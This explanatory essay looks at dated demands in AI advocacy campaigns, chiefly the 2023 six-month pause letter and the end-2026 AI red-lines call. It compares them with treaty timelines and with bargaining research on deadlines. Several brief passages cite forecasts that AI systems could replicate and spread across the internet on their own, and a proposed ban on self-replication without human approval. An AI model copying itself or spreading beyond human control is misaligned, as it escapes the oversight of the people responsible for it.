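# Dated demands in AI advocacy campaigns and what followed when the dates passed

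## What is a dated demand, and which AI campaigns have made one?

Campaigns about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes attach a date to their demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for.

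A dated demand is a public request that a named actor do something by a stated date or for a stated period. A duration demand is a request for a stop of fixed length, as in the 2023 letter (the "pause letter"). Other dated demands set a target date for a result, such as the end of 2026 for the red lines.

A demand with a target date can't be called missed until that date has passed, so the red-lines demand stays open until the end of 2026. Demands for a duration are harder to date. The pause letter sets no deadline and says only "immediately" and "at least 6 months". Six months from the date on the letter, 22 March 2023, is 22 September 2023, and the organisers marked that day in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It was not really a deadline, because the six months would have run from the start of a pause, and no pause began. A laboratory that stopped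 training in July 2023 would have had to hold off until January 2024 to comply. The request for an immediate stop had already gone unmet in the spring.

A demand worded as a duration can set a target date. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within a year", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This sets a target date of November 2027, because Guterres wants a result by then and did not ask anyone to stop work in the meantime.

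### The vocabulary of the campaigns

An open letter is a published letter to a particular person or group, usually with a list of supporters' names. It has no legal force. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI had released eight days before the date on the letter. Developers make such a model in a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, which can take months. The pause letter does not define a measure for "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked about this, the organisers suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could cover all runs above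 some threshold. They did not name a figure. The letter also requires the pause to be "public and verifiable" without giving a method of verification. Gaps like these make it harder to tell whether an addressee has complied, though nobody had to settle that question in practice in 2023.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term covers stronger models as the technology improves, so a request about "frontier AI" in 2026 concerns far more capable systems than the same request would have in 2023. GPT-4, by contrast, is a specific model that frontier models surpassed long ago. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that can compete with the best humans at almost any task. Superintelligence would far surpass the best humans, and there is no agreed test for either AGI or superintelligence.

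A moratorium is a temporary suspension of an activity, often ordered by an authority. The pause letter uses the word only for its fallback, in which governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Journalists used the word more loosely, and Fortune (2023) described the whole request as a six-month moratorium. A moratorium also does not need an end date. In September 2026 a group of organisations and experts asked for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, under the headline *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* on the website of the Business and Human Rights Centre.

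CeSIA and The Future Society define red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, a ban on a use such as mass surveillance binds the people who deploy a system, even if the system is technically capable of it. A ban on a behaviour such as self-replication binds the developer, who has to build a system that will not copy itself without human approval, even when someone instructs it to.

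### Forecasts, commitments and conditions

A dated demand is easily confused with a dated forecast, which is a prediction that something will happen by a certain date. The organisers of the red-lines call cite such a forecast from safety evaluations that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In those evaluations, experts forecast that AI systems could become able to replicate and spread across the internet on their own as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

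A dated commitment is a promise by a company or government to do something by a certain date. States made one on 21 November 2026 at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international text on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A campaign can also demand a dated commitment. Guterres wants every major AI company to commit to running all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to the UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. A company could satisfy that request immediately by making the promise, but could still break it in 2030.

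A conditional demand has no calendar date and holds until some condition is met. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. The red-lines organisers have since made a conditional demand too. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until developers can do it safely. It recalls the end-2026 date for red lines and also asks governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", which conveys urgency but sets no deadline that governments could miss.

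These distinctions matter once a date has passed, because a wrong forecast reflects on the forecaster, while a demand may go unmet for reasons that lie entirely with the addressee. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump told the assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" that his country would have no part in. If governments fail to agree on red lines for that reason, the failure is evidence about US policy, not about whether the dangers the campaign describes are real.

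People can also ask for things they do not expect to get. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the pause letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He said this after the outcome was known, and it was a convenient thing to say, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in March. But it fits the organisers' FAQs, dated nine days after the letter, in which they conceded that the governance measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said they hoped a pause would channel political will towards those measures.

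Still, demands and forecasts overlap somewhat, because anyone who sets a date for a demand implies that the addressee could meet it by then. If that was never possible, the missed date is evidence against the campaigner's judgement, whatever the addressee's reasons.

The red-lines call combines a demand with a forecast, which its organisers use to justify the date. Under the question "Why 2026?" they argue that waiting longer could leave less technical and political room for effective intervention while cross-border harm becomes more likely. They cite the replication forecast and the expectation that superhuman programming ability may soon be possible. The demand and the forecast can be checked separately. Governments might sign an agreement even though the forecast dangers arrive late or never, or they might do nothing while AI advances as the organisers feared. In the second case the demand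 would have failed, although the reasoning behind its date would have held up. Signatories can also support the demand without fully accepting the forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the call and quoted its end-2026 date, but wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon", which the call applies to AI surpassing human capabilities.

A missed date or a failed forecast may harm a campaign's credibility, meaning how far an audience believes its claims and takes its requests seriously. The effect may differ between the public, officials, researchers and companies.

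### The main cases

Six months after the letter called for a pause, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute itself acknowledged that a pause had not happened.

Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the year is not quite over. But the parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, and JURIST reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the November conference from even authorising negotiations. States can hardly conclude a treaty within weeks when they have not agreed to negotiate it, so the deadline has in effect been missed. Mills (2026) already counts it as missed in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*.

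Governments have taken steps on red lines, but these fall short of the agreement the signatories want. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). It is a little unclear what would count as success by 31 December. In its headline request, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an agreement that is already operational and has robust enforcement, but the next steps its organisers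 sketch for the same date are only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

The deadlines for Guterres's two other requests are still years or months away. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the newer request as a call for a "globally inclusive" framework, which would presumably have to include the governments that did not join the Paris Call.

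None of these five prominent demands has succeeded so far. Governments and companies have met other dated demands about AI, so these five don't show how often such demands succeed in general.

| Who asked | Whom | For what | By when | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and signatories of the pause letter | All AI laboratories, with governments as a fallback | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months (to 22 September 2023, counting from the letter's date) | Unmet; the pause did not happen |
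| António Guterres | States | A binding treaty on autonomous weapons | 2026 | In effect missed; no mandate to negotiate, and experts will draft a text in 2027–28 |
| CeSIA, The Future Society and signatories of the red-lines call | Governments | An international agreement on AI red lines, with enforcement | End of 2026 | Still open; no agreement yet |
| António Guterres | UN member states | A framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Within a year of 23 November 2026 | Still open |
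| António Guterres | Major AI companies | A commitment to power every data centre with renewable energy | 2030 | Still open |

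## Why do campaigns set dates, and how do they choose them?

A government can agree to an undated request and then put it off indefinitely. If the request has a date, a government that wants to delay has to ask for more time, and others can see that it asked. This happened in negotiations over the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At the first session, in December 1986, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the next would open on 23 February. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*, the European Community asked, with Japan's support, to postpone it until April, and the Soviet Union wanted to wait for a UNEP meeting in June. The United States, Canada, Argentina and the Nordic countries objected that everyone had known the February date for over a year. The delegates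 left the decision to UNEP's director. The talks did not wait for June, and UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that a third session opened on 27 April.

A date also helps allies divide up work. On 5 October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting all governments to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes what followed from the perspective of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) delegation. The invitation surprised the governments in the room, but the ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines backed it immediately. Austria then drafted a text, Germany hosted a meeting on verification, Belgium hosted a political conference and Norway hosted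 the negotiations. All four countries could plan their work around the same signing ceremony.

Journalists need an occasion to return to a story, and a date gives them one even if nothing happens that day. Axios and The Guardian both revisited the pause letter when its six months were up. A date also lets the public judge whether a demand was met. In January 2027 anyone will be able to check whether governments agreed on red lines by the end of 2026, apart from some argument over what counts as an agreement. If the deadline were "soon", nobody could show that governments had missed it.

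### Deadlines in bargaining

Research on bargaining gives campaigns some reason to think that deadlines produce agreements. Unions and employers often settle just before a strike, and litigants just before a trial. Williams (1983) found that in one sample of court cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial. Economists call this bunching the deadline effect. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found in laboratory experiments that the effect varied much less with changes to the bargaining set-up than other features of the outcome did.

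*Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* (Yildiz, 2004) attributes the deadline effect to the parties' overconfidence. In the model, two parties have to divide a dollar before a deadline and get nothing if they fail. At each moment, one of them, chosen at random, makes an offer. Whoever makes the last offer can keep almost the whole dollar, because the other party's only alternative is zero. If each party thinks it has an 80% chance of making that last offer, together they expect about $1.60 from a single dollar, so no earlier split can satisfy both, and they wait.

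More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the parties' estimates of their own chances of making the last offer. Their joint optimism is y = p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is 0.6 in the example. They hold out until the last moment if

e^(−rd) × (1 + y) > 1,

where d is the time until the deadline and r is the rate at which delay eats into the value of a deal. With y = 0.6, they will wait as long as waiting destroys less than 37.5% of the value. So a deadline can delay an agreement that the parties might otherwise have reached sooner, as well as force one at the end.

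A tight deadline can also make negotiations fail. At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained anonymously in pairs over how to divide a salary budget, and a pair that didn't agree in time earned nothing from it. The failure rate was 4.5% for pairs with ten minutes, 31.4% for pairs with 90 seconds and 38.1% for pairs with 45 seconds. Even the most hurried pairs exchanged several offers, so lack of time to type does not explain the difference. Time pressure mattered more for pairs whose first proposals were far apart, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hurry governments with very different views of AI. But the evidence is mixed. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) reviewed earlier experiments and found that time pressure made negotiators more willing to concede in most of them.

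All these results depend on what happens to people who miss the deadline. The students lost their earnings, litigants have to go to trial, and employers face a strike. A campaign's date usually has no such consequence. Governments that have not agreed on red lines by 31 December 2026 can keep talking on 1 January on the same terms. Missing the date brings only whatever criticism the campaign can stir up, and anyone who doesn't mind the criticism has no reason to hurry. The deadline effect is therefore weak evidence about whether governments will rush to agree in December.

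A date has more force when someone who controls the process attaches a consequence to it. In the landmine negotiations, for example, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels in June 1997 supporting a total ban. Nobody could force a reluctant government to sign the treaty, but only states that supported the declaration could vote when negotiations on the text opened in Oslo on 1 September. The others could attend as observers.

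### Dates taken from forecasts

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defends its target date, the end of 2026, mainly by pointing to what AI may soon be able to do. It cites a replication forecast that gives late 2025 as the earliest date and 2027 as the median. The earliest date was only weeks or months away when the campaign launched, and the median leaves about an even chance that the capability arrives later than 2027. The same forecast would have supported a target date in mid-2026 or mid-2027 about equally well.

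The organisers also cite the companies' own assessments of how much their newest models could help someone misuse biology. These range from medium risk at Anthropic to high risk at OpenAI. If those ratings are right, they are a reason to act immediately, but not a reason to choose December 2026 over any other month.

Treaties also take time to come into force, which is another difficulty with deriving the date from the forecast. The Mine Ban Treaty came into force on 1 March 1999, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, almost 15 months after the first signatures. The Montreal Protocol took a little over 15 months. With a similar lag, a red-lines treaty signed on 31 December 2026 would take effect in spring 2028, after the median date in the forecast. For a treaty to be in force by the end of 2026, as the campaign's request for an "operational"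 agreement seems to imply, governments would have had to sign it in early October 2025, less than two weeks after the campaign began. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing to apply the rules from the day they sign, or by choosing a political agreement that needs no ratification. But if the organisers had based the date on the forecast alone, they should probably have picked an earlier one.

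Uncertainty in a forecast might help a campaign. Yildiz also analyses a deadline that could fall at any moment within some period. Holding out is then risky, because the chance to make a deal may disappear before the favourable moment comes. In the model, the parties settle almost at once if they can exchange offers often and their bargaining strength can shift quickly. In theory, a campaign that persuaded governments that the danger could arrive at any time in the next few years might do better than one that named a day.

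The comparison with AI is loose, however, because the parties in the model know they will get nothing once the deadline passes. Governments disagree about how bad the arrival of such AI would be, and they could still negotiate afterwards. Yildiz also notes that some delay may persist when many parties bargain, as they would over a worldwide agreement.

### Dates taken from the diplomatic calendar

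The red-lines organisers propose next steps that follow the calendar of international meetings. States could endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July could then define them more precisely in an outcome document, and a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement could follow by the end of the year. The campaign launched during the General Assembly's session in September 2025, so its target date allowed time for roughly one full round of annual meetings.

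Campaigns that tie their dates to scheduled meetings don't have to persuade anyone to convene a special conference. Ministers will attend these meetings anyway, and officials need something for them to announce. But the dates don't reflect how long the participants need to agree on a text, and if one meeting produces nothing, the next starts without the groundwork that the campaign's plan assumed.

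Governments sometimes set a target of this kind for themselves. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, along with a resolution on further talks. The resolution authorised UNEP to reopen negotiations "with a 1987 target" for a binding protocol, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). It also required UNEP to prepare for the formal negotiations by first holding a workshop on the science and the costs of controls.

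### A length that sounds bearable

The Future of Life Institute gave no direct reason for choosing a six-month pause. It came closest in its FAQs, where it argued that six months is "not long enough" for other countries to catch up. It also stressed that the request applied to a very small pool of actors and left most AI research alone. These are arguments that a pause would have few drawbacks. The institute conceded in the same FAQs that the governance work would take longer than six months, so the number probably reflects what the organisers thought laboratories might tolerate rather than an estimate of how long the work would take.

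A pause short enough to be harmless to the laboratories may also be too short to achieve much. The letter asked for "at least" six months, which allows for an extension, but laboratories that had agreed to six months might well have refused a seventh.

The institute's FAQs cite as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and the halt led up to the conference, where researchers and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for the rest. The pause letter asked laboratories and experts to develop safety protocols during the pause, but named no meeting at which they would adopt them.

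### How long have comparable treaties taken?

The red-lines campaign launched on 22 September 2025, 465 days before its deadline of 31 December 2026. Its organisers cite several treaties as evidence that states can agree on prohibitions, and states reached agreement on two of them in a comparable time.

| Agreement | Starting point | Signing | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Axworthy's invitation, 5 October 1996 | 3 December 1997 | 424 days |
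| Montreal Protocol, from the mandate to negotiate | March 1985 | 16 September 1987 | About 30 months |
| Montreal Protocol, from the first negotiating session | 1 December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 289 days |
| AI red lines | Campaign launch, 22 September 2025 | Target: 31 December 2026 | 465 days |

Sources differ on Axworthy's deadline. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website gives October 1997, but Maslen and Herby give the end of that year. A Canadian speech at the signing ceremony, published by the Acronym Institute, refers to a challenge to return "just fourteen months later", which fits the later date.

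On these figures, 465 days is not absurdly short. But much of the work on the landmine treaty was done before the period counted here began. More than 40 states supported a total ban by May 1996, when a review conference of the UN's conventional weapons treaty failed to reach consensus on one. The autonomous-weapons talks ran into the same consensus rule in 2026. Austria circulated its first draft of the landmine treaty within weeks of Axworthy's invitation, and could borrow from the conventional weapons treaty and the convention on chemical weapons.

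The landmine negotiators also made their task easier. They dealt with a single type of weapon. Some governments wanted detailed verification, but the ICRC urged them not to let that question delay the ban. In Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle any point on which consensus failed, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, but the other delegations refused. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, before its scheduled three weeks ended.

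Moving this fast meant that some of the most important military powers stayed out of the treaty. The organisers seem to have accepted that risk from the start. According to the speech at the signing, they had once thought that even a handful of countries coming would be an achievement, but 121 governments signed in Ottawa.

The ozone negotiators got a fast result, with the main producers taking part. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) lists the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and several large European states among those at the first session. The United States proposed a freeze on the chemicals, followed by cuts of perhaps as much as 95%. Delegates had scientific assessments and two workshop reports, and they worked from a fifth revised draft. When they could not agree on which substances to cover, the chairman had them start with one group, the fully halogenated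 chlorofluorocarbons, and leave the others for later. The scope stayed narrow. The initial negotiations covered eight chemicals, according to a US negotiator's oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. Several proposals also included regular reviews, which made it easier to accept modest controls first and tighten them as the science developed.

Still, the process took longer than the 289 days from first session to signing suggest. Governments had already tried and failed to agree on controls alongside the Vienna Convention in 1985, and preparatory meetings took up much of the time in between. *Ozone Diplomacy* counts 24 states that signed on the first day. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* gives 46, but that is the total that eventually signed.

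Two other precedents the campaign cites are less useful for judging its timetable. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows again that willing states can agree on a prohibition without the largest military powers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, shows that a binding treaty on AI is possible. But the campaign itself describes the convention as essentially technology-neutral, so governments did not have to agree on the kind of technical limits that red lines on AI behaviour would need.

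The red-lines campaign started with fewer of these advantages. Civil-society groups set its date, whereas the landmine date came from a foreign minister who could host the signing. The organisers endorse no specific red lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their ten or so examples range from nuclear command to the manipulation of children, covering far more than one weapon or eight chemicals. They also want auditable verification, an issue that the landmine negotiators did not allow to delay their treaty. Verification could be a serious obstacle for AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line.

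The first expert meeting on the treaty text began 294 days before the first signatures, the Brussels conference ended 159 days before them, and the Oslo conference opened 93 days before them. On the same schedule, a red-lines treaty ready for signature on 31 December 2026 would have needed a first expert meeting by 12 March, broad support for a draft by 25 July and a negotiating conference by 29 September. Somebody would have had to circulate the first draft around the end of 2025.

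The organisers' next steps are slower than this, since they would only open the way to negotiations by the end of 2026. The landmine process reached a similar point on 10 December 1996, when the General Assembly urged states to pursue a binding agreement, and states signed the treaty 358 days later. If governments took the suggested step on the last day of 2026 and then moved as fast as the landmine negotiators, they would sign a treaty in late December 2027.

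## What did the six-month pause letter ask for, and what happened when the six months ended?

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter called on all key developers to begin a six-month pause immediately, which left no time for negotiations. If they did not, it called for governments to impose a moratorium.

OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 during the pause, because the request did not cover products already on the market. The letter asked for outside experts to audit the safety protocols developed during the pause, and for developers to help policymakers regulate AI much faster. It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions that could cope with economic and political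 disruption.

The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is much harder than stopping for six months. *Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), recounts that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist the institute had consulted on the letter, asked a researcher who had run early experiments with GPT-4 whether the model had developed goals of its own. The researcher answered, "We have no idea". A laboratory that took the letter's standard literally would have had little chance of resuming after six months.

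The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. A list of prominent signatories that the institute issued in May 2023 includes three researchers at Google's DeepMind and the chief executives of two smaller developers, Stability AI and Conjecture. It also includes Nico Miailhe, then president of The Future Society, which later helped to launch the red-lines call. Nobody on the list gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation. An Anthropic spokesman told Fortune that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, but made no commitment on the company's behalf.

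The letter is dated 22 March but came out on 28 March, after someone shared the embargoed text on social media. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that pranksters added false names, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Counted from publication, the six months would have ended on 28 September 2023.

### Objections and replies

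Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month moratorium better than none but thought the letter understated the danger. He wanted to shut development down altogether because he did not expect humanity to become much readier for smarter-than-human AI in the foreseeable future. If he was right, a six-month pause would have left laboratories about as unprepared as before.

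The institute had no complete answer to this, because it had already conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months. It could have pointed to the safety standard in its letter, which might have kept laboratories from resuming for years. But its FAQs described the request as a pause "for 6 months", omitting the letter's "at least", so it is doubtful that the institute would have held laboratories to the standard.

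Other critics objected to the harms the institute had chosen to stress. The letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what AI systems can do and distracts from what companies are already doing with them. Their examples were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for their products' output.

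The institute replied that it took these harms seriously too, and that nobody had to choose between present and future risks. That is a fair defence of its policy list, since liability rules and audits would help with both, but a weaker defence of the pause, which would not have stopped any harmful system already in use. The charge of hype has held up less well, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2023 and the institute had said it might be wrong about how soon that would happen.

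The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought a pause would do damage. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" in comments collected by Kahn (2023) in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and pointed to useful new applications in education, healthcare and food. He saw no realistic way to carry out a pause without government enforcement, and he considered it awful policy for governments to halt a technology they don't understand. The letter also turns to governments if the laboratories fail to act, so Ng and the institute agreed that a pause might need government enforcement but disagreed about whether governments should impose one.

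Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which a company that wanted to slow down would lose ground if its rivals did not. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, made a similar argument about countries. He expected the research to continue in China if it stopped in the United States. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reports both objections.

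The institute answered that the laboratories themselves would probably like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. But a company will be reassured by its rivals' promises only if it can check that they are keeping them. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust each other to observe one. The letter therefore had a serious gap because it did not explain how to verify the pause, although verification would not have helped with companies that did not want to stop.

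Some people also suspected that the pause would favour some companies over others. Two days after the letter was published, Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that setting the limit at GPT-4 mainly held back OpenAI, while its competitors, some of whom employed signatories, could improve their products until they reached that level. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Elon Musk's involvement strengthened the suspicion. He had left OpenAI on poor terms, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. In July 2023, less than four months after the date on the letter, he announced his own AI company, xAI.

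Musk did not break the letter's terms by founding a company, because a newcomer could train models for a long time before any of them surpassed GPT-4. But he added a competitor to what the letter had called an "out-of-control race". His conduct shows little about the motives of the thousands of others who signed, many of whom had no stake in an AI company.

### How much would a pause have stopped?

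OpenAI was the letter's most obvious addressee. On 13 April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In remarks that Gizmodo published, he said an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training it in the next six months.

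If these statements were accurate, OpenAI probably did not train GPT-5 between 22 March and 22 September 2023. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus found this ironic because he read the letter as a proposal to pause essentially only GPT-5. Altman gave no reason, but Marcus guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that the company was waiting for better ideas before spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

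This was not compliance in any useful sense, because Altman was describing OpenAI's plans, which the company could change at any time and nobody outside could check. He also made no promise to the other laboratories, so his remarks gave them no reason to hold back. The episode does suggest that a pause would have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than those arguing over the letter implied.

The amount of computation used in training is a rough way to compare the other models of the period, and the institute itself suggested this measure. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By Epoch's estimates, the best-known models that rivals released during the six months used much less computation than GPT-4: Google's PaLM 2 (May) used about a third as much, Anthropic's Claude 2 (July) about a fifth, and Meta's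 Llama 2 (July) less than a twentieth. All three companies could have trained and released these models during a pause.

Google's Gemini is the main exception. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini and presented the finished models in December. Epoch estimates that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, two and a half times the figure for GPT-4. Google has not published the dates of that run, but some of it probably fell within the six months. If so, a pause that bound Google could have delayed Gemini Ultra by up to half a year. Companies may also have made large runs that they never disclosed, but on the public evidence, a pause would have interrupted very few.

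A limit based on the size of training runs also missed other kinds of progress. At the MIT event, Altman predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models" and expected OpenAI to improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). He added that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. Altman had an interest in making the letter look irrelevant, but he was right that a laboratory could give GPT-4 new abilities by connecting it to other software, without starting a training run that the pause would have covered.

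Ng's worry about lost applications looks exaggerated because most of the products that companies were then building ran on existing models, which the proposed pause did not cover.

### Verdicts at six and twelve months

The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* acknowledged that a "pause never materialized" and added that competition between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* compared the supposed pause to a starting gun, citing the rush to put chatbots and image generators into every product, newer models from OpenAI, and heavier investment by Meta and Amazon. These examples show how little the letter dampened enthusiasm for AI. But the letter had allowed much of this activity, so they are poor evidence of how many training runs a pause would have prevented.

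Axios was less critical, judging that the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, because the debate had deepened public unease. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that the coming British summit on AI safety was now the best chance of "slowing down" development, which Axios noted was a subtle change from the original goal. In the same article Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the people who wrote the letter of "virtue signaling" that had hurt their standing with developers.

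The signatories disagreed about how much had changed. In statements the Future of Life Institute gathered for the occasion, Bengio welcomed a groundswell of alarm and found governments very open to dialogue, while Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. In his newsletter, Marcus gave the letter some credit for governments' attention to AI. But he mildly regretted signing because people kept misreading the letter as hype or as a call to ban all AI research. He did not expect a moratorium soon, since too many people stood to make money from AI.

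The institute did not set a new date. For the six-month anniversary, it asked for compulsory registration of large stocks of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licences only for developers who proved their systems safe. The news site Semafor asked the institute's president, Max Tegmark, whether another letter was needed. He answered that the proposals already existed and politicians now had to act on them.

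A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure for even larger systems, contrary to Altman's prediction of an end to giant models. Aguirre called the letter's measures more urgent than ever and listed safety protocols, regulators, liability and research funding, but he did not repeat the call for a six-month pause.

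### Was publicity the aim from the start?

Tegmark judged the letter a success by a different standard. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he repeated that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many who worried about it were afraid of being called Luddites. He thought the letter had done this astonishingly well. But he was speaking with hindsight, so it matters what the organisers were saying in the spring.

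The letter argues that society has paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and that "we can do so here". It does not mention starting a conversation. In its FAQs of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and use the time to coordinate on safety. It added that the letter and the proposed pause could also help channel political will. When describing the reaction, the institute said it was pleased that the letter had given voice to an undercurrent of concern, but it did not present this as the letter's purpose.

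Tegmark also argued for a real pause in a podcast interview that spring. According to *The case for halting AI development*, a listener's summary of the interview, he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes, and he believed that enough public pressure could slow the race. In this argument, publicity is a means of getting a pause. The summary says the interview was recorded a few hours before the letter came out, while Struckman and Kupiec place it about a month after Tegmark signed. Either way, it was long before September.

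These statements undercut Tegmark's later ranking of the goals. In March the pause was the central hope and political attention a further benefit, but by September he had put the debate first. He may still have remembered his expectations correctly, since someone can hope for a pause, think it improbable and value the debate anyway.

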